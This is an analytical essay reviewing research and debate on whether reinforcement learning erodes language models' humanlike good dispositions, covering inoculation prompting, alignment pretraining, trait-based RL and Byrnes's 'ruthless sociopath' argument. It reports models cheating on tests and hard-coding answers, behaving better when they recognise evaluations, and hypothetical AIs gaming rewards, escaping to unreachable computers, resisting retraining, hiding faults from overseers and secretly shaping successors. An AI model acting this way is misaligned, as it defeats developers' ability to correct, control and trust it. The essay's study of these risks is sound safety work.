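In Anthropic's November 2025 experiment, inoculation prompting prevented most of the wider misbehavior by giving the model permission to cheat. Two papers from the previous month, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in supervised fine-tuning. The developer adds a sentence asking for the unwanted behavior to each training prompt, then leaves that sentence out when people use the model.

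In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small base model only on programming solutions that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test case in the prompt. With ordinary training prompts, the model learned to do the same. When the training prompts asked for code that passed only that test case, the model hard-coded less and wrote more correct solutions. With two of the four wordings they tried, it solved more problems correctly than it had before training. The researchers think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples. The method also reduced flattery, abusive replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

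A simpler experiment helps explain why. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on math questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the finished model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals.

They suggest that the added sentence makes the Spanish less surprising. In imitation learning, the usual measure of error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the right text. If the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1 percent, the error is 4.6, and training has a lot to change. If the added sentence raises the probability to 95 percent, the error is only 0.05, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. By the same reasoning, an example of cheating that someone asked for doesn't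 push the model towards a less decent character.

Tan and colleagues taught a model to write in capitals under the name Alice and in Spanish under the name Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. This is good evidence that an inoculation prompt has to make the model expect the behavior.

Wording can matter a great deal. In the flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing sentences that strongly bring out the bad behavior before training. In four of their five cases, how strongly a sentence did this predicted how well it would work, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no sentence got the untrained base model to cheat at all, so this method could not help in choosing one.

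Developers also have to know what to ask for, which is easy when a researcher has written the cheating examples but harder in RL, where a model can find a loophole nobody knew about.

### What inoculation leaves behind

Tan and colleagues also tried "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: one of insecure code, one of reward hacking examples, and one of only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the sentence almost completely prevented the broad misalignment, but the models kept the narrow habit. For example, a model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code after the sentence was removed.

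So a general sentence about evil seems to protect the rest of the character without removing the cheating, while the more specific sentences about hard-coding reduced the cheating itself. Protecting the character matters more for premise 3 of the interlude argument, which depends on ruthlessness spreading, but it doesn't much help a user whose code has a security hole.

The broad misalignment may not be completely gone either. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) "You write insecure code" could bring it back, even though they hadn't used that prompt in training and it doesn't ask for any wider misbehavior. They describe results like this as mysterious. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment in inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 under various system prompts, including a harmless one. The models also misbehaved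 when told to be malicious and evil, but that is weaker evidence because the prompt asks for misbehavior.

These results suggest that inoculation partly makes a tendency conditional on a cue instead of removing it. That could be a serious problem in ordinary work. If a model learns that cheating is acceptable when the prompt permits it, it might treat a hurried user's "just make the tests pass" as permission to cheat, even though the user hasn't given it.

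Wichers and colleagues left RL to future work and proposed a version that differs from Anthropic's. In Anthropic's experiment, the model could see the permission while it worked. In theirs, the model would answer an ordinary prompt, and the developers would then train it on that answer as if the prompt had asked for cheating. This would give the model less encouragement to cheat during training, but many of its answers would be honest, so the added request would often not match the answer. It is somewhat reassuring that adding such requests to clean data in the SFT experiments caused no significant loss of performance, though it made the model worse at following instructions in one of two settings tested.

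### Stories about well-behaved AI

Another approach is to give the model better dispositions before RL starts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For two versions, they added synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text and included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. Where the AI behaved well, the text often described it considering a bad action and explained why it chose a better one.

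The researchers then gave the models thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each base model picked the bad action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
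| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding the good stories worked much better than removing the bad ones, and the effect carried over to situations the added stories didn't cover. The effect also lasted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained with good stories picked the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the version trained on ordinary text.

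Post-training didn't preserve all the effects of earlier training, though. Afterward, the model that had seen extra stories of bad AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may have targeted bad behavior more easily because the model had learned more about it.

Adding the good stories only in the last 1 percent of base-model training gave a rate of 15.2 percent after post-training, against 13.2 percent when the stories ran throughout. A company could therefore try the method on a base model it already has, with fairly little extra training. Average performance on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs and see how much of that was chance.

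The important gap in Tice and colleagues' experiment is that it did not include RL methods such as RLVR. The post-training consisted of SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. People sometimes group DPO with RLHF, but Byrnes thinks it usually has more in common with imitation learning. So the experiment shows that dispositions from pretraining can survive more training of a similar kind. Tice and colleagues also tested whether the good stories protected a model against emergent misalignment, and found no benefit.

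A rough calculation shows why the benefit of good stories may not survive RL. Reducing bad choices from 45 to 9 percent multiplies the odds of a good choice by about 8. Under the formula for RL with a KL penalty, with β at 0.1, the bad choice would need to score only 0.21 points higher to cancel that advantage. Good stories therefore help where good and bad behavior score about the same. They offer little protection where cheating scores much higher, and their effect doesn't grow when developers add more RL.

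### Written principles

Developers can also specify the character they want during post-training. In character training, they train the model on replies that fit a described set of traits and follow principles set out in a written constitution. In Constitutional AI, the model criticizes and revises its own answers before reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A related method, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers.

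A list of rules can't cover every situation, so much depends on whether a model extends its principles sensibly to new cases. In a review of earlier work, OpenAI researchers cite a study in which a single principle, "do what's best for humanity", improved behavior to some extent beyond a handwritten list of specific faults. One would expect this if the principle changed the model's character and not just separate habits.

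But a model can learn a principle without acting on it, as o3 showed when it cheated in METR's tests. Training on a constitution can teach a model what its developers want, but if RL on other tasks rewards different behavior, the two kinds of training work against each other.

### Rewarding good behavior

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make RL itself part of the solution. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They then used a language model to turn these descriptions into difficult conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own grading criteria.

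One example in the paper shows the intended difference. A user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative, says they don't need a doctor and asks only for calming films. The comparison model lists films, while the model trained on the traits warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, suggests medical supervision, and then recommends films.

The trait conversations made up 5 percent of the RL data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mix. The comparison model was trained on the standard mix alone, with the same amount of computing power. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers hadn't used to build the training data. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the differences were statistically significant improvements, and three were statistically significant declines.

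The next experiment limited the trait conversations to health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This suggests the training taught more than habits specific to health conversations, which should have made little difference to programming or to deception in unrelated tasks. The result is the reverse of emergent misalignment, since narrow training in good behavior had broad good effects.

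The conversations alone don't explain the result. A model trained with the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven.

Some of the trait-trained model's gain came from refusing more often. On the alignment tests, it refused 23.9 percent of the time, while the comparison model refused 13.2 percent of the time. In everyday chat, the rates were 2.7 and 1.5 percent, a difference many users would notice. But the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

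A model might also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 points. That is encouraging, but it is well below the average gain across all 53. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, or the model may have behaved better in the more artificial evaluations because it recognized them as tests.

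These results are the most favorable evidence so far on the exchange rate, because the trait-trained model behaved better without losing any measured ability. It solved 30.5 percent of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, versus 23.4 percent for the other model, and it also did better on graduate-level science questions. However, the main comparison is between two models after RL, so it measures the benefit of the 5 percent without showing how much the other 95 percent took away. The score of 0.400 on the cheating test is also far from a loss of zero.

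### Does the good behavior last?

In the first of two attempts to push the models into bad behavior, Jagadeesh and colleagues prompted them to play a careless medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell less, from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded equally well to a prompt for a careful adviser, so the trait-trained model hadn't just stopped following instructions.

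The researchers also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far the damage spread. This time they compared the trait-trained model with one from before RL.

| Evaluation | Change in the model from before RL | Change in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice (HealthBench) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
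| Following OpenAI's behavior rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad health advice, but the trait-trained one kept much more of its good behavior elsewhere. Because the other model had no RL, the researchers can't tell whether the traits caused the difference. They say a large amount of RL might entrench some kinds of good behavior regardless of what it rewards. That would be a surprising problem for the dilution version of the interlude argument, which holds that RL weakens a model's good dispositions.

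The experiment's later training had the model imitate examples of bad medical advice. It did not include a long RLVR run with loopholes, the kind of later training that matters most here, where the model could find its own ways to cheat and would be rewarded each time one worked.

### Compassion that faded

Training for ordinary helpfulness may even weaken a model's values. In another 2026 experiment, researchers further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on synthetic text that encouraged compassion for animals. They then post-trained copies for either general helpfulness or programming, with SFT or the RL algorithm GRPO.

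| Post-training | Animal compassion score after helpfulness training | Score after programming training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.7% | 65.2% |
| RL (GRPO) | 18.7% | 32.0% |

Under both methods, helpfulness training left the models with much less compassion than programming training did. The interlude argument, according to which training for human approval is fairly harmless and training on automatically checked tasks is the main danger, implies the opposite. A possible explanation is that questions about animals look more like helpfulness conversations than programming tasks, so helpfulness training had more effect on the models' answers.

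Even if programming training leaves compassion for animals intact, it might damage other values, such as honesty about code, which this experiment didn't measure.

The difference between the rows seems to support premise 3 more strongly, because scores were lower after RL than after SFT in both fields. But the scores depend on the models' ability to answer the questions as well as their values. In a similar experiment, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the untrained base model scored only 10.3, and any training greatly improved its ability to answer. SFT may have raised the scores partly by teaching the models to answer properly.

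The compassion gap appeared in several languages, but a 25.5-point gap on an English test of moral reasoning disappeared in a multilingual version of the test. The researchers take this to mean that the model absorbed compassion more deeply than the reasoning skills it gained in post-training.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* also found that models trained on text about animal welfare showed more compassion for people than models trained on text about urban density, which the researchers chose as another left-leaning topic. The animal-welfare models also seemed more suspicious of offers to change their values, and deferred less to users. This resistance would be useful if later RL threatened to erode a model's good values, but it would also make bad values harder to correct.

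### From these experiments to the leading models

Most of these studies used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the later training was imitation. The OpenAI experiment is much closer to what companies do, because it mixed the remedy into standard RL data. But its health results come from step 200 of training, while ProRL trained its small model for thousands of steps. The two counts are only roughly comparable because steps differ in size, but a remedy that works in a short run could fail in a longer one.

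Unlike the stories in pretraining, the OpenAI method can grow with RL. If developers keep trait conversations at 5 percent of the mix, they add training in good behavior whenever they add RL. The method can also change which behavior is rewarded, instead of relying on a head start from before RL. Its weakness is that a grader has to judge whether a reply was honest or merely sounded honest, and Greenblatt's experience with overselling suggests that graders already get this wrong on difficult tasks.

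It's also unclear how much of a model's behavior a better character would control. If one character governed everything, a model that did well on one alignment test should usually do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a wide range of these tests and found an average correlation of only 0.107. This is higher than chance would produce, but weak enough that a model could be truthful about medicine and still cheat at programming.

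Good conduct in conversation and cheating on scored tasks can apparently increase together. OpenAI's models improved steadily on the beneficial traits from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which alone looks like evidence against dilution. But METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. A developer who watches only the conversations could therefore wrongly conclude that a remedy had worked.

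A more convincing test would start with two copies of a model, one with a remedy and one without, and put both through long RLVR runs that contain loopholes. Researchers would test them at intervals, on scored and unscored tasks and under many system prompts. If the remedy had changed the tendency to cheat itself, the treated copy should behave better under all of those conditions, but if it had only made cheating depend on a cue, some combination of task and prompt should bring the cheating back. Researchers would also need to compare the copies at equal skill, since a remedy could appear to preserve niceness just by slowing learning.

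## What if reinforcement learning comes to supply most of an AI's ability?

The remedies tested so far all begin with a model that has already learned humanlike dispositions from text. An AI that got nearly all its ability from reinforcement learning (RL) might have no such dispositions to protect. This is the replacement version of the interlude argument. Some well-known researchers are trying to build such an AI.

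### Learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, predicted that AI agents would soon learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Silver worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

They think companies have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. Human data also can't contain a theorem that nobody has proved. An agent that generates its own experience avoids both problems. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

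Silver and Sutton imagine agents that act for months or years, with rewards based on measured results. In their example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, or someone can eat the cake and report how it tasted. Relying on the expert limits the agent to recipes the expert can appreciate. Silver and Sutton also expect agents to find more efficient ways to think than human language, so the agents' reasoning would probably be much harder to read.

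They concede that earlier RL agents never moved from simulations with a precise score to open-ended real-world problems. They think agents that can operate computers, combined with newer RL methods, can now do so.

### Choosing the reward

An agent that maximized one fixed measurement, such as profit, couldn't serve users with different goals. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest using a neural network as the reward function. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the network might calculate the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how much each measurement counts toward the reward.

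Silver argued on a podcast that such a system, if asked to make paperclips, would notice people's distress and change course before it covered the world in paperclips. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers.

Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but thinks the proposed reward would make it dangerous. His first objection is specification gaming. For example, if the reward depends on steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker.

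Suppose the reward is one point per hour of sleep plus one point per 1,000 steps. Good advice might get the user to 8 hours and 10,000 steps, for 18 points. A paint shaker that records 100,000 steps would raise that to 108. If the user complains, the network can stop counting steps, but then the agent can score more by drugging the user to sleep longer. Byrnes argues that choosing cleverly among reward functions doesn't help if all of them are dangerous. Rewarding satisfaction has a similar problem, because the agent could force the user to report being satisfied.

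His second objection is that the agent may learn the wrong goal even from a good reward. In the kind of RL he has in mind, the agent judges plans with a value function, a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong about a new kind of plan. Byrnes gives the example of the many people who refuse an addictive drug even though taking it would be rewarding. Some alcoholics also take medication that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect changing their own reward to fit what they already value. That's admirable in a person, but an AI that edited its reward function would be very hard to control. Training normally corrects the value function after the agent acts, but if the agent has just copied itself to a computer its developers can't reach, the correction comes too late.

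Byrnes makes a good case that nobody knows how to write a safe reward function for such an agent. But his scenarios, such as an AI that threatens to kill its user unless they exercise, mostly show what would score highly. As he says himself in his second objection, an agent may end up wanting something other than a high score, so its behavior is hard to predict from the reward alone.

### Why correcting faults might stop working

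Byrnes expects the usual cycle of finding faults and retraining to keep working, and to stay profitable, until an AI can anticipate retraining and plan around it. Such an AI might behave well until it had enough resources to resist being changed. Developers might see warning signs, such as clumsy attempts at concealment, but he fears they would train those away and think they had solved the problem.

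One possible safeguard is to reward only short-term results. An agent that tries to improve someone's fitness over the next hour has little reason to plot against its developers. Byrnes accepts that this might help, but the agent would lose the long-term planning that makes the approach attractive. Researchers at DeepMind who studied a related method called MONA treat strategies that people don't understand as a danger, while Silver and Sutton see them as a benefit.

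A commenter suggested that companies might have to solve specification gaming anyway to build extremely capable systems. Byrnes answered that ordinary retraining should be enough for models like o3, and he expected companies to correct o3's dishonesty "in the very near future" without any new ideas. But METR still found plenty of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

So correction has worked less well than Byrnes expected, even on models that he doesn't think are plotting to resist it. That makes his worry about stronger systems more plausible. But outside testers could still see the cheating, whereas his worst case requires an AI that successfully hides its faults.

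### Silver's new company

Silver has since left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he wants to build a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. Sequoia Capital, an investor, describes the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation."

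The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that the company would use Google's data centers and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that it had hired six senior people, four of them former colleagues of Silver's at DeepMind. Ineffable doesn't appear to have published a system or a research paper. The funding shows investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

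On safety, Silver says in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* that developing agents in simulations will let the company see how the agents treat others, including less intelligent beings. This is a sensible way to catch faults in a weak agent, but a stronger one might recognize the simulation and behave well only while inside it.

Sutton has cofounded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they believe the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning. If they are right, an agent's good behavior in Silver's simulations would be weak evidence that it would behave well in the real world. An agent that kept learning could also change after passing its safety tests.

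### Byrnes's "ruthless sociopath"

Byrnes expects the successor to language models to learn in roughly the way he thinks the brain does. One part of this "brain-like" AI would predict what will happen, another would judge how good that would be, and a third would choose actions. The AI would learn facts from human text without picking up new desires.

In February 2026, he argued that a superintelligence would be a "ruthless sociopath" unless someone invented a way to prevent it. He means an AI that doesn't care about people except when they affect its goals. It might still be polite for years if that was useful. His argument has five steps:

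1. An AI that can build companies or invent new sciences isn't acting at random, so there must be some explanation of how it finds actions that work.
2. The only explanations that work in practice are imitation of people and consequentialism, meaning a search for actions that bring about a desired result.
3. Imitation can't take an AI very far beyond what people have already done.
4. A superintelligence will therefore depend on consequentialism, whether it is a new kind of AI or a heavily modified language model.
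5. Consequentialist methods find whatever works, so they are ruthless by default.

For example, he says that such a system would treat a rule against lying as a rule against getting caught lying. He makes an exception for humans because of their inborn social drives, and he is trying to work out how those drives function so that developers could build something similar.

Byrnes defends step 2 partly by saying that if another route to superintelligence looked plausible, many people would be working on it and he would have heard about it. That is reasonable evidence about current research, but it doesn't rule out a method nobody has thought of yet.

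He illustrates step 3 by imagining millions of language models in a sealed simulated world for thousands of years. Humans invented science and industry without anyone giving them new training data, and he doubts the models could do the same. He thinks taking notes wouldn't be enough. If people who had never seen linear algebra tried to invent it in one-hour shifts, each leaving notes for the next, nobody would have time to understand the ideas well enough to add to them.

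The models would therefore have to keep updating their weights, which would require some way to choose the new ideas they trained on. If they used their own judgment, he expects mistakes to build up. If they chose ideas based on results, training on those results would eventually outweigh what they had learned from human text.

The sealed box is a forecast about what language models can do, and Byrnes has already had to adjust how he talks about that. In a 2026 interview, he said that he no longer predicts they will "plateau" and that he would probably have been surprised by how powerful they had become. He still thinks they struggle with truly new territory.

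Human text's share of the training data could also shrink faster than its influence. Suppose each round of new training is as large as the original pretraining. Human text would then be 10 percent of the total after nine rounds and 1 percent after 99. But if a decent model chose and wrote the new material, it might pass on its decency along with its knowledge. That would depend partly on the reward. Learning that a bridge design has failed gives a model no reason to become callous, but rewarding it for successful designs could lead it to fake the test results.

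### Could the AI stay decent?

One reader of Byrnes's argument thought regular character training had a better than even chance of keeping such an AI nice. Byrnes replied that character training depends on human text. Training a model to write "I will be honest" makes it more honest because people who write this usually are. If everyone in the training text lied right after promising honesty, the same method would teach the model to lie. He expects character training to become less effective as the model moves away from what it learned in pretraining. Developers could have an unchanging model judge the AI instead, but he thinks the AI would learn to fool it.

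Another reader compared AI training to human evolution. People were under pressure to seem like good allies, and the easiest way was often to be good allies, because it is hard to keep pretending to care about friends while exploiting them. The reader argued that similar pressure might work even better on AIs, because developers can watch them much more closely than people can watch each other. Byrnes answered that keeping two stories apart isn't hard, since people do it whenever they discuss a television plot and then the actors in it. In his view, lying is draining mainly for people who have normal social feelings.

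His better reply is that evolution shaped the human reward function, whereas AI developers normally choose a reward function and then train an agent on it. Developers could instead try many reward functions and keep the ones that produced kind agents, but they would still have to tell kind agents apart from ones that behaved well only when watched.

A third reader pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue considered nothing beyond the board, so although it wouldn't have given up a pawn to save humanity, it wouldn't have blackmailed its opponent either. Byrnes agrees that narrow systems can be safe in this way. But he expects companies to want AIs that can run a business on their own, and such an AI would have to understand blackmail.

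### Training on long tasks

Evan Hubinger, who wrote the Anthropic staff document that called most current models "pretty well aligned", worries about RL on long tasks that involve pursuing goals in the real world. This is a milder concern, and the problem could arise without a new kind of AI.

His example is Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. He thinks training a model to make as much money as possible on a task like this would directly select for gathering resources, gaining influence and staying in operation. When he published the document in late 2025, companies had done little such training, but he thought they were clearly moving towards it. He put the chance of catastrophe from this scenario below 50 percent.

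One commenter was much more optimistic, arguing that pretraining gives models such a large and detailed concept of goodness that RL would need an enormous amount of selection to overcome it. He thought developers could also use each model to oversee the next. The new model would be less capable than its overseer for most of its training, so developers could give it good values early and maintain them. He also expected progress to be gradual enough for developers to learn from their failures.

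Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but replied that if a task can't be done well without seeking power, any model that scores well on it must seek power, however well it understands goodness. He added that a misaligned model wouldn't need to take over the world itself, because it could secretly train its successor to share its goals. He expected the gap in ability between each model and the next to keep growing, which would make oversight harder. Another researcher objected that the gap is roughly constant on standard measures.

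Both sides need to know more about which behavior such tasks would reward. Suppose an honest vending business earns $1,000, while one that refuses valid refunds earns $1,200. RL would favor refusing refunds, but if angry customers then cost that business $300, RL would favor honesty. Honest shopkeepers also save money and try to stay in business, so those habits alone wouldn't make a model callous. The danger is greater if training rewards a model for evading its human supervisors.

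### Would a superintelligence stay in character?

In a forum debate about using personas to keep a superintelligence safe, one participant raised a different problem. He predicted that the AI would realize it wasn't the character its developers had trained it to play. He compared the AI to a good person who believes that goodness means serving God, then loses their faith, decides that what matters is how others feel, and stops following the church's rules. The AI could similarly reinterpret its training in a way its developers never intended.

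His opponent thought the motives that training had strengthened would persist. On this view, training data shapes how a neural network thinks, rather than being stored as a text the network can later reinterpret. He also asked why the change would happen only at superintelligence. Current models can understand the argument, he argued, so if they had hidden aims, some models should already have revealed theirs, perhaps to bargain for what they wanted.

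The first participant suggested that models might have wants they can't identify, like people raised without any information about sex. That's possible, but it makes the theory very hard to test, since a model with no hidden wants would look much the same. The opponent has better evidence from existing models, but that evidence doesn't show how a much more capable model would view its own character.

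### Why imitation might stay central

Imitation training uses text that people have already written, while an agent that learns from scratch has to collect its own experience, which can be slow outside games. If helping someone get fit takes a month, a million attempts made one after another would take more than 80,000 years. Running them all at once would require a million volunteers or a very good simulator.

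RL also has a poor record of producing general skills from scratch. Silver and Sutton say that researchers largely dropped that approach because models trained on human data could do so many more things. Even their two examples of the new era began with human data. AlphaProof started with human proofs, and DeepSeek's reasoning models with a pretrained language model. According to The Decoder, many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic still think language models can become much more capable.

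Byrnes can answer that the human brain learns general skills without copying behavior the way pretraining does. The brain shows that this kind of learning is possible, but evolution had already built its learning system and reward function. Nobody knows how long developers would take to find equivalents.

Once RL has produced a new skill in one model, other models can learn it by imitation. In distillation, developers train one model on another's outputs, so the second model can learn the skill without repeating all the trial and error. AI-written text also enters the pretraining data of later models, because developers add it or people post it online. One of Byrnes's critics pointed out that human knowledge also builds up through teaching, with each generation giving the next a better start. A million copies of one model could each spend a week learning something, and the next model could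 train on the results.

Byrnes thinks errors would accumulate if models kept learning from their own conclusions. Another commenter replied that the models could run experiments and consult people before adding anything to the training data. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake", though for a different reason than Byrnes's.

These are good reasons to expect imitation to remain important, but models might no longer be imitating people. If a model learns mainly from the outputs of an RL agent that cheats, it may learn to cheat too. Brain-like AI could use human text only as a source of facts. Imitation would preserve humanlike dispositions only if the AI copied behavior from its training text and that behavior was still worth copying.

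### What today's models can show

If reinforcement learning gradually weakens what a language model learned from imitating people, each new version will probably treat people worse than the last, so developers have a chance to catch the change as it happens.

The good behavior of today's models is weak evidence about how a system that never imitated people would behave. Byrnes thinks that language models are mostly nice and that their successors will be ruthless, so more examples of well-behaved language models are not evidence against his view.

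| Possible finding | Gradual dilution | Replacement by ruthless AI |
|---|---|---|
| Language models stay decent through much more RL | Evidence against | Little evidence either way |
| Language models become steadily more callous | Evidence for | Weak evidence for |
| An AI trained only by RL learns general skills | Little evidence either way | Evidence that such a replacement is possible |
| That AI cares about people even when it gains nothing | Little evidence either way | Strong evidence against |

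Language models provide some evidence against the broader idea that any highly capable AI must be ruthless. The optimist who replied to Hubinger argued that people who held this view before 2020 should now trust their theories less. That is a fair criticism of anyone who expected every kind of AI to be ruthless, but it applies less to Byrnes because his explanation depends on how a system learns.

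The two versions would also be less distinct if companies built a hybrid, such as an AI that starts as a language model and then learns for years from its own experience. People could learn something about how that AI started by studying current models, but they would have to keep testing it as it learned.

Even if today's models can't show how their successors will behave, they might help people make those successors safe. Byrnes doubts that this will happen automatically. By his rough estimate, people put a thousand times more effort into making RL agents powerful than into making them safe, and he sees no reason why companies would divide the work differently once language models were doing it.
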